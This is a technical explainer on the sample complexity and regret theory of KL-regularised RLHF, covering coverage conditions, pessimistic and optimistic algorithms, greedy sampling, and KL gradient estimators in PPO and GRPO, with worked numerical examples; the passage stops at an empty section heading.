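The theory is weak evidence that the penalty is why RLHF needs so little feedback. *Logarithmic Regret* notes that Claude and DeepSeek-R1 improved substantially with only tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps, and cites this as a sign that KL-regularised training is unusually efficient. But unlike most systems in traditional deep reinforcement learning, those models had already learned from huge amounts of text before this training. Separating the effect of the penalty from that of pre-training would require training the same starting model with and without the penalty, on several amounts of feedback.

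## Learning from a fixed dataset

A developer often has only one batch of feedback: a set of prompts, the responses π0 generated for them, and people's judgements of those responses. Theorists call learning from such a fixed dataset offline learning. Because the developer can't collect more feedback, what they can learn depends on which responses π0 generated. Coverage measures how well the data represent the responses that matter.

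### Three coverage conditions

The ratio π(a|x)/π0(a|x) compares how often a policy gives a response with how often the response appears in the data. If the ratio is 100, a response that makes up half of the policy's output makes up only 0.5% of the data. Coverage conditions limit this ratio, and they differ in which policies the limit applies to.

The strongest condition applies to every policy. For any response a, some policy always gives a, so the limit must be at least 1/π0(a|x). *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses a weaker condition that applies only to policies inside a "KL ball", meaning those whose average KL divergence from π0 is at most some κ. The weakest condition applies only to the best policy, π*. Let C be the largest value of π*/π0.

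A condition on the KL ball implies the condition on π* whenever the ball contains π*. With rewards between 0 and 1, a radius of κ = 1/β is always enough, because π* has at least as high a J as π0. Its KL penalty therefore can't exceed its gain in reward over π0, which is at most 1.

For the dull, decent and excellent bear stories, π0 writes the excellent story 5% of the time, so an arbitrary policy's ratio can reach 20. At β = 0.2 the best policy's ratio is 10.3. Among all policies no further from π0 than the best one, the largest ratio is 11.8.

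The KL ball helps much less when a response is very rare. If π0 gives a response a one-in-a-million probability, a policy within 1 nat of π0 can still raise it to about 7%. That is a ratio of about 72,000, compared with up to 1,000,000 for an arbitrary policy. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on KL divergence can allow enormous ratios, so they separately assume that the largest ratio in the ball is reasonably small. This condition is clearly weaker than full coverage when π0 gives some responses zero probability, because every policy in the ball must then do the same.

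### When the penalty guarantees coverage

With rewards between 0 and 1, C is at most e^(1/β), whatever the data. The Gibbs formula gives π*/π0 = exp(r/β)/Z(x), where the numerator is at most e^(1/β) and Z(x) is at least 1. The limit is 2.7 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.2, which is small enough for a moderate dataset. It rises to 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05, which is more judgements than anyone is likely to collect.

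The true value of C can be far smaller than the bound. At β = 0.05 the excellent story's ratio is only 20, because its probability can't rise above 1.

The same bound holds for the Gibbs policy of any estimated reward between 0 and 1. A learner can therefore use its estimates unchanged and still reach the 1/ε rate, but the amount of data it needs is multiplied by e^(1/β). *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) lists a guarantee of this kind and notes that its dependence on β is exponentially worse than for methods that adjust for uncertainty.

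### Why DPO needs more coverage

Song and colleagues argue that DPO needs the strongest condition, while RLHF with a separate reward model needs only the KL-ball condition. They call this kind of RLHF online because it samples responses from the current policy during training. The reward model scores those samples, so the method needs no new human judgements.

The argument uses three responses, of which π0 can produce only two. Suppose DPO's implicit rewards for those two are both too low by 0.01. The difference between them is still correct, so the policy fits the comparisons as well as the best policy does. But at β = 0.1, each has only e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, of its probability under the best policy. The remaining 9.5% of the probability goes to the third response, which has zero probability under π0, so the KL divergence is infinite and J is minus infinity.

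The DPO loss contains only the probabilities of responses in the data, so it doesn't depend on which other responses receive the missing probability. A method that samples from the current policy would draw the third response about one time in ten and incur its penalty.

A language model never gives a text a probability of exactly zero, but the problem remains if the probability is tiny. With 10^(−40) in place of zero and a third response of average quality, the regularised gap is about 0.85. The DPO loss allows such a policy, but whether training reaches it depends on the network and the optimiser.

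RLHF could fail in the same way if the reward model gave the third response an unlimited score. Song and colleagues rule this out by assuming bounded scores, on the grounds that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. DPO's implicit reward, β · log(π/π0), has no natural bound. If the learned reward has a mean squared error of e² on responses from π0, the gap is at most of order e times the largest ratio. This maximum is taken over all policies for DPO and over policies in the KL ball for RLHF.

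They then added a reverse-KL penalty to DPO, computed on fresh samples from the policy. They call the result hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) and tested it on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

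The theory predicts the fall in KL divergence. The win rates are less certain, since each is an average of three runs, with a standard deviation of up to 2.5 points. HyPO still did worse than PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better, a possibility their theory doesn't cover.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

Song and colleagues conjecture that covering π* alone is not enough for ordinary RLHF. The earlier example of an overrated one-in-a-million response supports this conjecture. All responses in that example are equally good, so π* equals π0 and C is 1, the best possible coverage. The gap at β = 0.05 is still 0.69. A dataset of 10,000 responses would almost certainly not contain the overrated response, so nothing in the data would correct the error.

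Pessimism solves this problem by lowering the estimated reward of responses with few ratings. Xiong and colleagues had already used it with this objective, but their guarantee had the 1/ε² rate. *Towards a Sharp Analysis* introduced an algorithm called KL-PCB, short for KL-regularised pessimistic contextual bandits, and proved a 1/ε rate for it. Ji, Di and colleagues analyse a version for a finite list of S prompts and A responses:

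1. Count the ratings N(x,a) for each prompt and response, and average them.
2. Subtract √( 4 · log(2SA/δ) / N(x,a) ) from the average, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. If a response has no ratings, treat its average as 0 and subtract 1.
3. Return the Gibbs policy for the resulting estimates.

With one prompt, ten responses and δ = 0.05, KL-PCB subtracts about 4.9/√N from the average rating of a response with N ratings. Suppose one response averages 0.9 over 100 ratings and another averages 0.6 over 5,000. Their adjusted rewards are 0.41 and 0.53. At β = 0.1, using the unadjusted averages would multiply the odds of the first response over the second by 20, whereas KL-PCB multiplies them by 0.3.

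If the first response is actually better, KL-PCB loses something by avoiding it. The loss is small when the best policy rarely chooses that response. However badly the learner underrates the one-in-a-million response, the gap is at most about 0.00000005.

### Why covering the best policy is enough

This asymmetry between overrating and underrating is the key to the proof. The earlier quadratic bound limits the gap to (1/β) · E_{q_t}[ Δ² ], where Δ is the reward error and q_t, for some t between 0 and 1, is the Gibbs policy for r + tΔ. The difficulty was that q_t might favour responses with large errors. With high probability, KL-PCB's estimates never exceed the true rewards, so Δ is never positive. Raising t then moves probability away from the responses with the largest errors, and the average of Δ² falls. It is therefore highest at t = 0, where q_t is π*:

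J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β) · E_π*[ Δ² ].

With pessimism, only errors on the best policy's responses matter. Zhao, Ji and colleagues also used pessimism to get their 1/ε rate for forward KL, though with a different decomposition.

The rest is counting. A response receives about n · d0(x) · π0(a|x) of the n ratings, and its squared error is of order one over that number. To average over the best policy, multiply by d0(x) · π*(a|x) and add up. The d0 factors cancel, which leaves the sum of π*/π0 over all prompts and responses, divided by n. Each of the S · A terms is at most C, so the gap is at most of order

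S · A · C / (β · n).

*Towards a Sharp Analysis* also proves that the dependence on C is unavoidable. For β below about 0.36 and C between 2 and e^(1/(4β)), every algorithm has some problem on which it needs at least on the order of

C · log N · min{ 1/(βε), 1/ε² }

samples, where N is again the size of the reward class.

An example with two responses shows why. Suppose β = 0.1 and π0 gives the better response a probability of 5%. If its reward is 0.29 higher than the other's, the best policy chooses each response about half the time, so C is about 10. An error of 0.05 in the estimated reward gap lowers the KL-penalized objective by about 0.003. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, estimating the better response's reward to within 0.05 takes about 100 ratings of that response, and a dataset sampled from π0 needs about 2,000 responses to include that many. If π0 gave the two responses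 equal probability, about 200 would be enough.

Coverage matters here because the KL gap depends on errors averaged over π*, while the data come from π0. A chi-squared penalty removes the mismatch. Its best policy multiplies π0 by 1 + (r − λ)/β, where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. As long as none of them reaches zero, the gap in the chi-squared objective is exactly

(1/(2β)) · Var_π0(Δ),

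averaged over prompts. The 1/ε rate that *Towards a Sharp Analysis* proves for such penalties therefore needs no coverage condition and no pessimism. The gain comes partly from an easier target, since the best policy under such a penalty stays closer to π0 and makes less use of rare, excellent responses.

### Strong and weak penalties

The bound S·A·C/(βn) grows without limit as β shrinks, but Ji, Di and colleagues show that KL-PCB's gap is also at most of order √(SAC/n) for every β, which is the smaller bound when β is below √(SAC/n). They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the smaller of the two bounds in the worst case, except by logarithmic factors.

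Take one prompt, ten responses and C = 10, and ignore constants and logarithms:

| Samples n | β at which the regime changes | Gap at β = 0.1 | Gap at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

With 10,000 samples and β = 1, the formula gives a gap of order 0.01. That is only an upper bound, because C can't exceed 2.7 at β = 1. In the proof, the omitted factors multiply S·A·C/(βn) by about 4,600 for ten responses and a 5% chance of failure, so the table shows how the gap scales but not how large a gap a developer could expect.

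The lower bounds needed two kinds of hard problem. With a strong penalty, the best policy spreads its probability over many responses, so a learner has to estimate many rewards, and its errors add up. With a weak penalty, the usual hard problem has a single best response. Its ratio C already grows with the number of responses, so a proof based on it misses a factor of √A.

Ji, Di and colleagues used ties instead. Suppose 10 of 30 equally common responses share the highest reward. A learner that maximises only reward can pick any one of them, giving a ratio of 30. As β shrinks, the optimal KL-regularised policy divides its probability among all ten, so C is only 3. The learner still has to tell good responses from bad ones with about n/30 ratings per response. The extra √A in the bound therefore comes more from the smaller C than from a harder problem.

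### When the actions are whole texts

The number of prompts times the number of responses is a meaningful measure when there are only a few possible replies, but it is useless for free text, because almost every text in a real dataset appears only once. KL-PCB's first step would have only one rating to average for each of these texts, and none for texts outside the dataset. The subtraction would then lower nearly every reward by the same amount, so the Gibbs policy would stay close to π0.

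Learning is possible only if a rating of one text carries information about others. The general version of KL-PCB fits a function from a known class and subtracts more from its estimate where functions that agree on the data could still disagree. Its guarantee replaces S·A·C with D*² · log N, where D*² is the coverage measure D² averaged over the best policy's responses. The two-stage analysis by Zhao and colleagues needed the maximum of D² over all responses. If rewards are linear in d features and the data vary enough in all of them, D*² and log N are both roughly of order d, however many texts there are.

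Song and colleagues show the difference in a small simulation. They gave each of 100 responses 16 features and collected 10,000 comparisons among 50 of them. The best response was not among those 50, but both DPO and a reinforcement-learning method made it more likely. A second test used 500 unrelated responses, with comparisons among only half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, although the data contained no information about the quality of those responses.

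Nobody can compute the uncertainty term exactly for a large neural network. *Towards a Sharp Analysis* points to heuristics that approximate it, but Song and colleagues describe an earlier pessimistic method for comparisons as computationally intractable and hard to scale to language models. The guarantee also assumes that the true reward belongs to the chosen class, which is hard to verify for text.

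### Coverage and computation

Features can make the amount of feedback manageable, but finding good responses may still take a lot of computation. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) measure feedback by the number of ratings and computation by the number of samples drawn from the model. Their learner can choose which responses people rate, unlike one with a fixed dataset.

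With that freedom, good coverage is not necessary for learning from few ratings. Foster and colleagues cite an algorithm that needs on the order of d²/ε² ratings for d features, however small the probability of good responses under π0. But they prove that any algorithm in their framework must either collect ratings for a constant fraction of all possible responses or draw at least on the order of

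min{ C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2) }

samples in the worst case. At β = 0.05 with 8,000 features, both exponentials are about 22,000, so C sets the limit unless it is larger than that.

The proof uses a problem in which one excellent response is hidden among many others. The learner knows a response's features only after sampling it. It can find the excellent response either by sampling repeatedly from π0, which takes about C attempts, or by guessing which policy would produce that response, which takes a number of guesses exponential in d.

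Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose computation grows polynomially with C. It draws many pairs of responses from π0 but collects ratings only for pairs whose features differ in a direction the existing ratings don't cover well. Extra sampling therefore improves coverage without using more human feedback. The algorithm uses on the order of d²/(βε) ratings when ε is below β. Even after training, it takes on the order of C samples from π0 to produce one response, because it uses rejection sampling.

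For long responses, C can be very large even when each token is well covered. If the best policy makes every token of a 100-token response 1.5 times as likely as π0 does, the ratio for the whole response is 1.5^100, or about 4 × 10^17. Foster and colleagues show that exploring token by token can replace this ratio with a token-level one, provided that the best policy has a suitable token-by-token representation. This is a strong assumption because the best policy's token probabilities are hard to compute.

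## Learning while collecting feedback

A developer who collects feedback in rounds can use what the model has learned so far to choose which responses people judge next. Theorists call this online learning. In each round, the learner receives a prompt, samples a response from its current policy, gets a judgement and updates the policy. Regularised regret, the sum of the regularised gaps over T rounds, measures the learner's performance.

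In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner that always picks the action with the highest estimated reward can get stuck. If a good article happens to get no clicks at first, a news site using this rule stops showing it and never gets the data to correct the estimate. The usual remedy is deliberate exploration, choosing uncertain actions partly to learn about them. RLHF may not need it, because the Gibbs policy is random and keeps sampling responses with low estimated rewards.

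### How the Gibbs policy explores

With estimated rewards between 0 and 1, the Gibbs policy never raises a response's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β), the limit that guarantees coverage in a fixed dataset. It also never lowers one by more than the same factor, because Z(x) is at most e^(1/β):

π(a|x)/π0(a|x) ≥ e^(−1/β).

The learner therefore never completely stops sampling a response that π0 can produce.

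The Gibbs policy explores well under a strong KL penalty but hardly at all under a weak one. Suppose π0 gives each of two responses a probability of 0.5. The first always earns 0.5. The second earns 1 three quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. If the second response's first rating is 0, the learner estimates that it is worse by 0.5. At β = 0.2, the Gibbs policy still samples it in 7.6% of rounds, and new ratings soon correct the error. At β = 0.02, the odds against sampling it are e^25 to 1, so the learner would sample it about once in 72 billion rounds.

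### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

*Logarithmic Regret*, by Zhao and colleagues, adds deliberate exploration with an algorithm called KL-UCB (KL-regularised upper confidence bound). After each round, the algorithm fits a reward function to all the ratings by least squares. It then adds a bonus to each response's estimated reward, larger where the reward is more uncertain, and samples the next response from the Gibbs policy for the total. Adding this bonus is a form of optimism, the opposite of the pessimism that helps with a fixed dataset.

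Ji and colleagues give a simple version for K possible responses and no prompts. They add a bonus of √( 2 · log(TK/δ) / n ) to the average rating of a response with n ratings, where δ is the permitted probability of failure, and cap the total at 1. With K = 10, T = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the bonus is about 5.8/√n. If one response averages 0.5 over 10,000 ratings and another averages 0.4 over 400, their totals are 0.56 and 0.69. At β = 0.1, the raw averages would multiply the odds of the second response over the first by 0.37, but the totals multiply them by 3.7.

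For a general class of N reward functions, Zhao and colleagues prove that the regret of KL-UCB is at most of order

d · log(N · T/δ) / β,

where d is the eluder dimension, a measure of how hard the class is to explore. The previous bound for this setting grew like √T. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies √T by 10 but log T by only 1.5.

The logarithm comes from combining optimism with the quadratic bound on the gap. That bound averages the squared reward error over some policy between the best one and the learned one. When the estimates are never too low, the average is highest under the learned policy, which is also the policy that collects the next rating. KL-UCB therefore gathers data where its errors widen the gap. The squared error shrinks roughly like 1/t, and adding up 1/t over T rounds gives about log T. The older proofs added up the errors themselves, which shrink like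 1/√t, so their sum grows like √T.

The eluder dimension describes how often new data can surprise the learner. A response is surprising if two candidate reward functions that nearly agree on all past responses disagree about it. The eluder dimension is the sum of the squared surprises, each capped at 1, over the worst possible sequence of T prompts and responses. An older definition by Russo and Van Roy counted the surprises regardless of their size.

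If K responses have unrelated rewards, ratings of one response give no information about another. The first rating of each response counts as a full surprise and the nth as about 1/n of one, so the total is of order K · log T. If rewards are linear in a few features, ratings of some responses help predict the rest, and the eluder dimension depends on the number of features instead of K. For a large neural network, the eluder dimension can be enormous.

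Zhao and colleagues also extend the result to decision problems with H steps, where each action can affect what happens next. Ignoring the size of the function class, the regret is then of order H² · d · log T/β, where d is the sum of the eluder dimensions of the H steps. Their proof replaces the best policy with the learned one a step at a time. Successive policies differ at only one step, so the bandit argument applies to each replacement.

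This extension assumes Bellman completeness. The learner estimates the value of each step from its estimate for the next step, and Bellman completeness requires that applying this update to any function in the learner's class gives another function in the class. This is a stronger assumption than requiring the class to contain the true values. RLHF on single replies doesn't need the extension, but training on conversations or tool use might.

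### Sampling without a bonus

Wu, Yang and colleagues dropped the bonus in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025). In each round, their algorithm samples one response from the current policy and another from π0, then collects a preference between them. It refits the reward by maximum likelihood and computes the Gibbs policy for the new estimate. They call this greedy sampling because it uses the estimate unchanged, but the policy remains random.

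If people's preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the regret is at most of order

e^(2/β) · d · log(N · T/δ) / β.

The exponential factor is e^(1/β) in the main theorem but e^(2/β) in the appendix proof. The bound grows with T in the same way as KL-UCB's. Wu and colleagues also prove a logarithmic bound for general preferences, which don't have to come from a reward. The goal there is the equilibrium policy of a two-player game, and the factor in the appendix proof is much larger, e^(9/β)/β³.

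Experiments with the Bradley-Terry version used a small problem with six responses, rewards linear in the features, and β = 1. Over five runs, greedy sampling and two optimistic versions had regret curves of nearly the same shape, though greedy sampling ended with slightly higher regret. Further tests with β = 1/2 and β = 1/3 also converged. These penalties are strong for language-model training, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen at β = 0.02.

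### The exponential factor

The proof needs the factor e^(2/β) because the learner measures its errors on responses from one policy, while the quadratic bound averages them over responses from another. The probabilities that two Gibbs policies assign to the same response can differ by up to that factor, which is a harmless 7.4 at β = 1 but 485 million at β = 0.1.

With rewards between 0 and 1, keeping π0 and never training loses at most 1 per round, so the regret is at most T. At β = 0.1, the bound for greedy sampling is worse than this bound until T reaches several billion, even before multiplying by d and the logarithm. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the factor is about 3 × 10^43.

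Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether this factor is fundamental. Some exponential factor is unavoidable for a learner that gets ratings and samples only from its own policy. In the example with two responses at β = 0.02, the better response's first rating is 0 a quarter of the time. When that happens, the learner loses about 0.25 per round for billions of rounds.

Their own algorithm would not get stuck this way, because it draws the second response in each pair from π0. The underrated response appears there in half of the rounds at any β, and the comparisons quickly correct its estimate. Much of the exploration therefore comes from continuing to sample the reference model. For the same reason, the e^(2/β) bound looks pessimistic whenever π0 gives all the good responses a reasonable probability.

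### When greedy sampling has the better guarantee

Wang and colleagues removed the eluder dimension from the bound for greedy sampling. They prove that its regret is at most of order

e^(2/β) · log T · log(N · T/δ) / β,

both for ratings and for Bradley-Terry comparisons. Their argument takes the limit on probability ratios further. Every earlier policy sampled each response at a rate within a factor of e^(2/β) of any other Gibbs policy's rate. All the past data therefore help to estimate the rewards that matter now, and there is no need to count how often a new response could surprise the learner.

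Greedy sampling has a better guarantee than KL-UCB when e^(2/β) · log T is less than d. The table shows how large d has to be for this to hold when T = 100,000, ignoring constants.

| β | e^(2/β) | Greedy sampling has the better bound if d exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 31 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 630 |
| 0.2 | 22,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.1 | 485 million | 5.6 billion |

A rich reward class favours greedy sampling, and a weak penalty favours optimism. With d = 1,000, the favoured method changes at β of about 0.45. KL-UCB also has a bound of order √(d · T) that doesn't depend on β, so its guarantee remains useful when the penalty is very weak.

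For general preferences, Wang and colleagues reduce the exponential factor to e^(3/β) without the eluder dimension, or to e^(1/β) with it. At β = 1, these factors are about 20 and 2.7, compared with about 8,100 in the earlier proof. They achieve this by bounding more directly how far the learned policy is from its strongest opponent in the game.

A simulation compared greedy sampling and KL-UCB using three prompts, three responses, five candidate reward functions and ratings as feedback. Each run lasted 5,000 rounds, and the results were averaged over ten runs at each of ten penalty weights from β = 2 down to β = 0.0005. Greedy sampling had much lower regret when the penalty was strong or moderate. KL-UCB had lower regret when the penalty was weak, because greedy sampling could keep choosing inferior responses.

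The direction of this result matches the theory, but the theory doesn't predict where the change happens. With only nine combinations of prompt and response, d can't be much more than 70, so the bounds favour greedy sampling only for β above about 0.9. Greedy sampling probably did better even at values of β well below that.

The two simulations also seem to disagree at β = 1, where greedy sampling was slightly worse than optimism in one and clearly better in the other. The size of the bonus may explain this. Wu and colleagues multiplied their measure of uncertainty by 0.3 or 0.5, whereas the bonuses in the theorems are large enough to cover nearly every possible error. A large bonus makes the learner spend many rounds on responses it could already have ruled out. Wu and colleagues' greedy learner also compared its responses with samples from π0, unlike the greedy learner in the later simulation.

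### A nearly exact answer for a short list

With K possible responses and ratings as feedback, Ji and colleagues come close to finding the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee. There are two regimes:

- If β is above √(K/T), the regret of KL-UCB is at most of order (K/β) · log² T, and no algorithm can guarantee less than order (K/β) · log( β² · T/K ).
- If β is below √(K/T), its regret is at most of order √(K · T · log T), and no algorithm can guarantee less than √(K · T), up to a factor of log K.

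The first upper bound improves on the general theorem for KL-UCB, which gives K² for this problem. The main remaining gap is one factor of log T. Ji and colleagues suspect this factor comes from requiring the bound to hold with high probability in all T rounds at once.

With K = 10 and T = 100,000, the regimes meet at β = 0.01, where K/β and √(K · T) both equal 1,000. K/β falls to 500 at β = 0.02, where the penalty at most halves the regret, and to 100 at β = 0.1. This comparison ignores logarithmic factors, which are large here, since log² T is about 133. When they are included, the first upper bound is smaller than the second only for β above about 0.4.

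The lower bound for strong penalties uses a problem in which half of the responses have uncertain rewards. After t rounds, the gap is still of order K/(βt), with the same dependence on K as the sample complexity. Summing over rounds gives K/β times a logarithm. The logarithm therefore comes from having to learn many rewards accurately, and no exploration strategy can avoid it.

In simulations with four responses and a million rounds, the worst regret over a range of reward gaps grew like √T without a penalty. With a penalty, the growth gradually slowed, and it slowed sooner for larger β. None of these bounds contains an exponential factor, which is the clearest theoretical argument for adding a bonus. But as with a fixed dataset, bounds that depend on the number of possible responses are useless for free text.

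### Finding only the best response

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that even logarithmic regret makes greedy methods look worse than they are. Regularised regret keeps rising until the learner has every probability in the Gibbs policy right, but a developer who uses the reward model to pick the best of several responses only needs it to rank that response first.

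The paper therefore measures temperature-zero regret, which is the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response with the highest learned reward. This measure has no KL penalty. The learner still collects feedback by sampling responses from the Gibbs policy.

Suppose two responses have rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, so people prefer the better one 60% of the time. The probability that the worse response wins a majority of comparisons is about 2% after 100 comparisons and about 0.003% after 400. The average regularised gap after 400 comparisons is still about a quarter of its value at 100, because it depends on the exact size of the estimated reward difference.

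Kang proves that the total temperature-zero regret of greedy sampling stays below a fixed limit no matter how many rounds it runs. With a fixed dataset sampled from π0, the number of comparisons needed for an expected shortfall of ε grows only like log(1/ε). This is consistent with the 1/ε² lower bound for reward alone, because that bound relies on problems whose reward differences shrink along with ε, and the theorem excludes those problems.

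It does so by assuming that, for every reward function in the learner's class and essentially every prompt, one response beats all others by at least a fixed margin. Kang defends this by arguing that people can't reliably notice very small differences. But near ties are common in text, because changing one word of an excellent answer often gives another excellent answer. People's inability to tell the two answers apart is a reason to expect the assumption to fail, although choosing the worse one would then lose little reward.

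The fixed limit can also be very large. For pairwise comparisons, with rewards centred on zero and at most B in magnitude, the proof gives a constant that grows like e^(8B/β), which is about 3,000 at B = 1 and β = 1, and about 5 × 10^34 at B = 1 and β = 0.1. The result for a fixed dataset avoids this factor because all its responses come from π0.

The simulations use the same kind of problem as those of Wu and colleagues. Temperature-zero regret fell almost to zero before round 100 at all three penalty weights, which ranged from β = 1/3 to β = 1. However, Kang chose a problem with a clear best response to each prompt, rejecting 46 candidates before finding one in which the best response always led by at least 0.2. The average lead was 1.9, which corresponds to people choosing the best response over the runner-up 87% of the time.

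The measure fits some uses of a reward model better than others. An ordinary chatbot samples its answer from the trained policy, so the probabilities of responses other than the highest-scoring one matter too. Picking the highest-scoring response is safe only if the learned reward has no large errors, because the KL penalty no longer protects against them.

### Rare responses and the cost of a bonus

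Deliberate exploration helps most when a good response is rare under π0. Suppose π0 nearly always gives an ordinary response with a reward of 0.5, and gives an excellent one with a reward of 1 with probability one in a million. At β = 0.02, the best policy almost always gives the excellent response, and its regularised value is 0.22 higher than π0's.

A greedy learner that estimates the unseen response at 0.5 or lower has to wait about a million rounds for π0 to produce it, and accumulates about 220,000 in regret in that time. KL-UCB sets its estimate for the unseen response to the highest possible reward. With T = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, it would be sampling that response in half of its rounds by the time the ordinary response had about 700 ratings.

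The same behaviour becomes a drawback when there are many rare responses and most are bad, because the learner has to try each one unless they share features, and people have to judge the results. In free text, many of the most unfamiliar responses are nonsense. With a small β, even a moderate bonus can outweigh the very low probability that π0 gives them.

For a large neural network, a bonus is also as hard to compute as the uncertainty term that pessimistic methods subtract. In their experiment on general preferences, Wu and colleagues found an earlier optimistic method too difficult to implement even with six responses, so they instead sampled several responses and kept the best one.

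Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2024, builds optimism into direct preference optimisation instead of adding a separate bonus. Zhao and colleagues list it among several methods that deliberately bias the training objective towards optimism. XPO optimises the policy directly from comparisons and needs no coverage assumption. Its guarantee covers problems in which the next state is predictable, as when a model writes a reply. The number of samples it needs still grows like 1/ε², as in other analyses that use techniques from ordinary bandits.

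The simulations of greedy sampling and KL-UCB used at most six possible responses. Wu and colleagues call for large-scale experiments to compare greedy sampling with other methods. A useful test would vary β and include prompts that the starting model rarely answers well, because in theory a bonus matters most for those prompts.

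## Where training departs from the model

The theorems about J assume that training finds the exact best policy for an estimated reward, that each response has a single score, and that the interaction ends after one response. Some departures from these assumptions only make the result approximate, so more samples and longer training would still bring the policy closer to the Gibbs policy. Others change the target, so even perfect training would end at a different policy.

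### Noisy gradients

PPO and GRPO estimate each policy update from a batch of sampled responses, which makes the estimate noisy. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) maximised J on a small problem with 100 possible responses. With correct gradient estimates, the policy settled some distance from the Gibbs policy, and taking more samples per step reduced that distance. Sampling noise therefore makes the result approximate, but the target is still the Gibbs policy.

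Clipping also mainly affects the path the policy takes during training. With the usual limit of 20%, it removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 to more than 0.012 in one batch, but it never limits increases for a token that starts at 0.9. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for mathematical reasoning from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises the upper limit to 28% so that the probabilities of rare tokens can rise further.

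GRPO does change the best policy, because it rescales the reward. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation, s. Subtracting the average doesn't change the best policy, but dividing by s while keeping β fixed has the same effect as keeping the reward and multiplying β by s. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, s is 0.5 when half the answers are right and about 0.1 when 99% are. The penalty is then effectively about five times weaker on a prompt with 99% right answers than on one with half right, so the effective β varies between prompts and over the run.

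### Estimating the KL divergence from samples

Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so training also estimates the penalty from samples. For a response a drawn from π, let u = π0(a|x)/π(a|x). Three estimates are common:

K1 = −log u,  K2 = ½ · (log u)²,  K3 = u − 1 − log u.

The average of K1 under π is the reverse KL by definition. K3 has the same average because u averages 1 under π, and K3 itself is never negative. K2 has a different average, but it is close to the reverse KL when the two policies are similar.

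For the two bear stories, the reference assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and the policy assigns 0.9 and 0.1, so the reverse KL is 0.368. K1 is 0.588 for the first story and −1.609 for the second, while K3 is 0.143 and 2.391. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, K1 and K3 both average 0.368, but K2 averages 0.285.

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that GRPO uses K3 because it has lower variance than K1 and can't be negative. The variance advantage depends on how far the policy has moved. For a 55-45 policy, the standard deviation is 0.0007 for K3 and 0.1 for K1. For the 90-10 policy, both are about 0.67.

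K3 can also become very large when applied to a whole response instead of to each token. If π0 makes each of 100 tokens 1.2 times as likely as π does, u is 1.2^100 and K3 is about 83 million, while K1 is about −18. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses K2 to avoid this exponential growth.

### Reward or loss

PPO for RLHF subtracts the KL estimate from the reward and treats it as a fixed number. GRPO instead adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it.

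These choices can produce different gradients because changing the policy π changes both the estimate for each response and how often each response is sampled. Differentiating the estimate in the loss captures only the first effect, and putting it in the reward captures only the second. The correct gradient of the estimate's average under π is the sum of the two. For K1, the first effect averages zero, so putting K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, while putting it in the loss gives no penalty on average.

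The two stories show all four cases. If p is the probability of the first story, the reverse KL rises with p at a rate of log(p/(1−p)), which is 2.20 at p = 0.9. The table gives the average rate that each method uses. The last column comes from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), which tested all four on language models.

| Estimate and place | Rate at p = 0.9 | Effect on the two stories | Language-model training |
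|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 2.20 | Penalises reverse KL | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | No penalty, only noise | Often unstable |
| K3 in the loss | 4.44 | Penalises forward KL | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | −2.25 | Pushes the policy away from π0 | Partial or complete collapse |

The negative rate in the last row may explain the collapse. The second story has become rare under the policy, so its K3 is large. Subtracting a large number from its reward makes the story rarer still, which raises its K3 further. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse more generally to the method's high bias and variance.

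Putting K3 in the loss changes the target. Tang and Munos prove that its average gradient is the gradient of KL(π0‖π), which they call the reverse KL and most RLHF theorists call the forward KL. In their small problem, the policy approached the forward-KL optimum, β · π0/(λ − r), and more samples did not bring it to the Gibbs policy. For the dull, decent and excellent stories at β = 0.2, the forward-KL optimum writes the excellent story 71% of the time, compared with 52% for the Gibbs policy. Tang and Munos describe the penalty as accidental because it comes entirely from the u − 1 added to reduce variance.

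Real responses have many tokens, which adds another complication. In the earlier two-token example, the policy chose its first token with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and its second token added 0.19 nats of KL only after the likelier first one. Raising the likelier token's probability increases the total KL at a rate of 2.20 + 0.19, where the 0.19 comes from reaching that second choice more often. A loss that treats each token separately leaves out the 0.19. Tang and Munos point out that, with K3, such a loss doesn't follow the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses. The forward-KL formula is therefore exact only for single choices.

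### How much the gradient matters in practice

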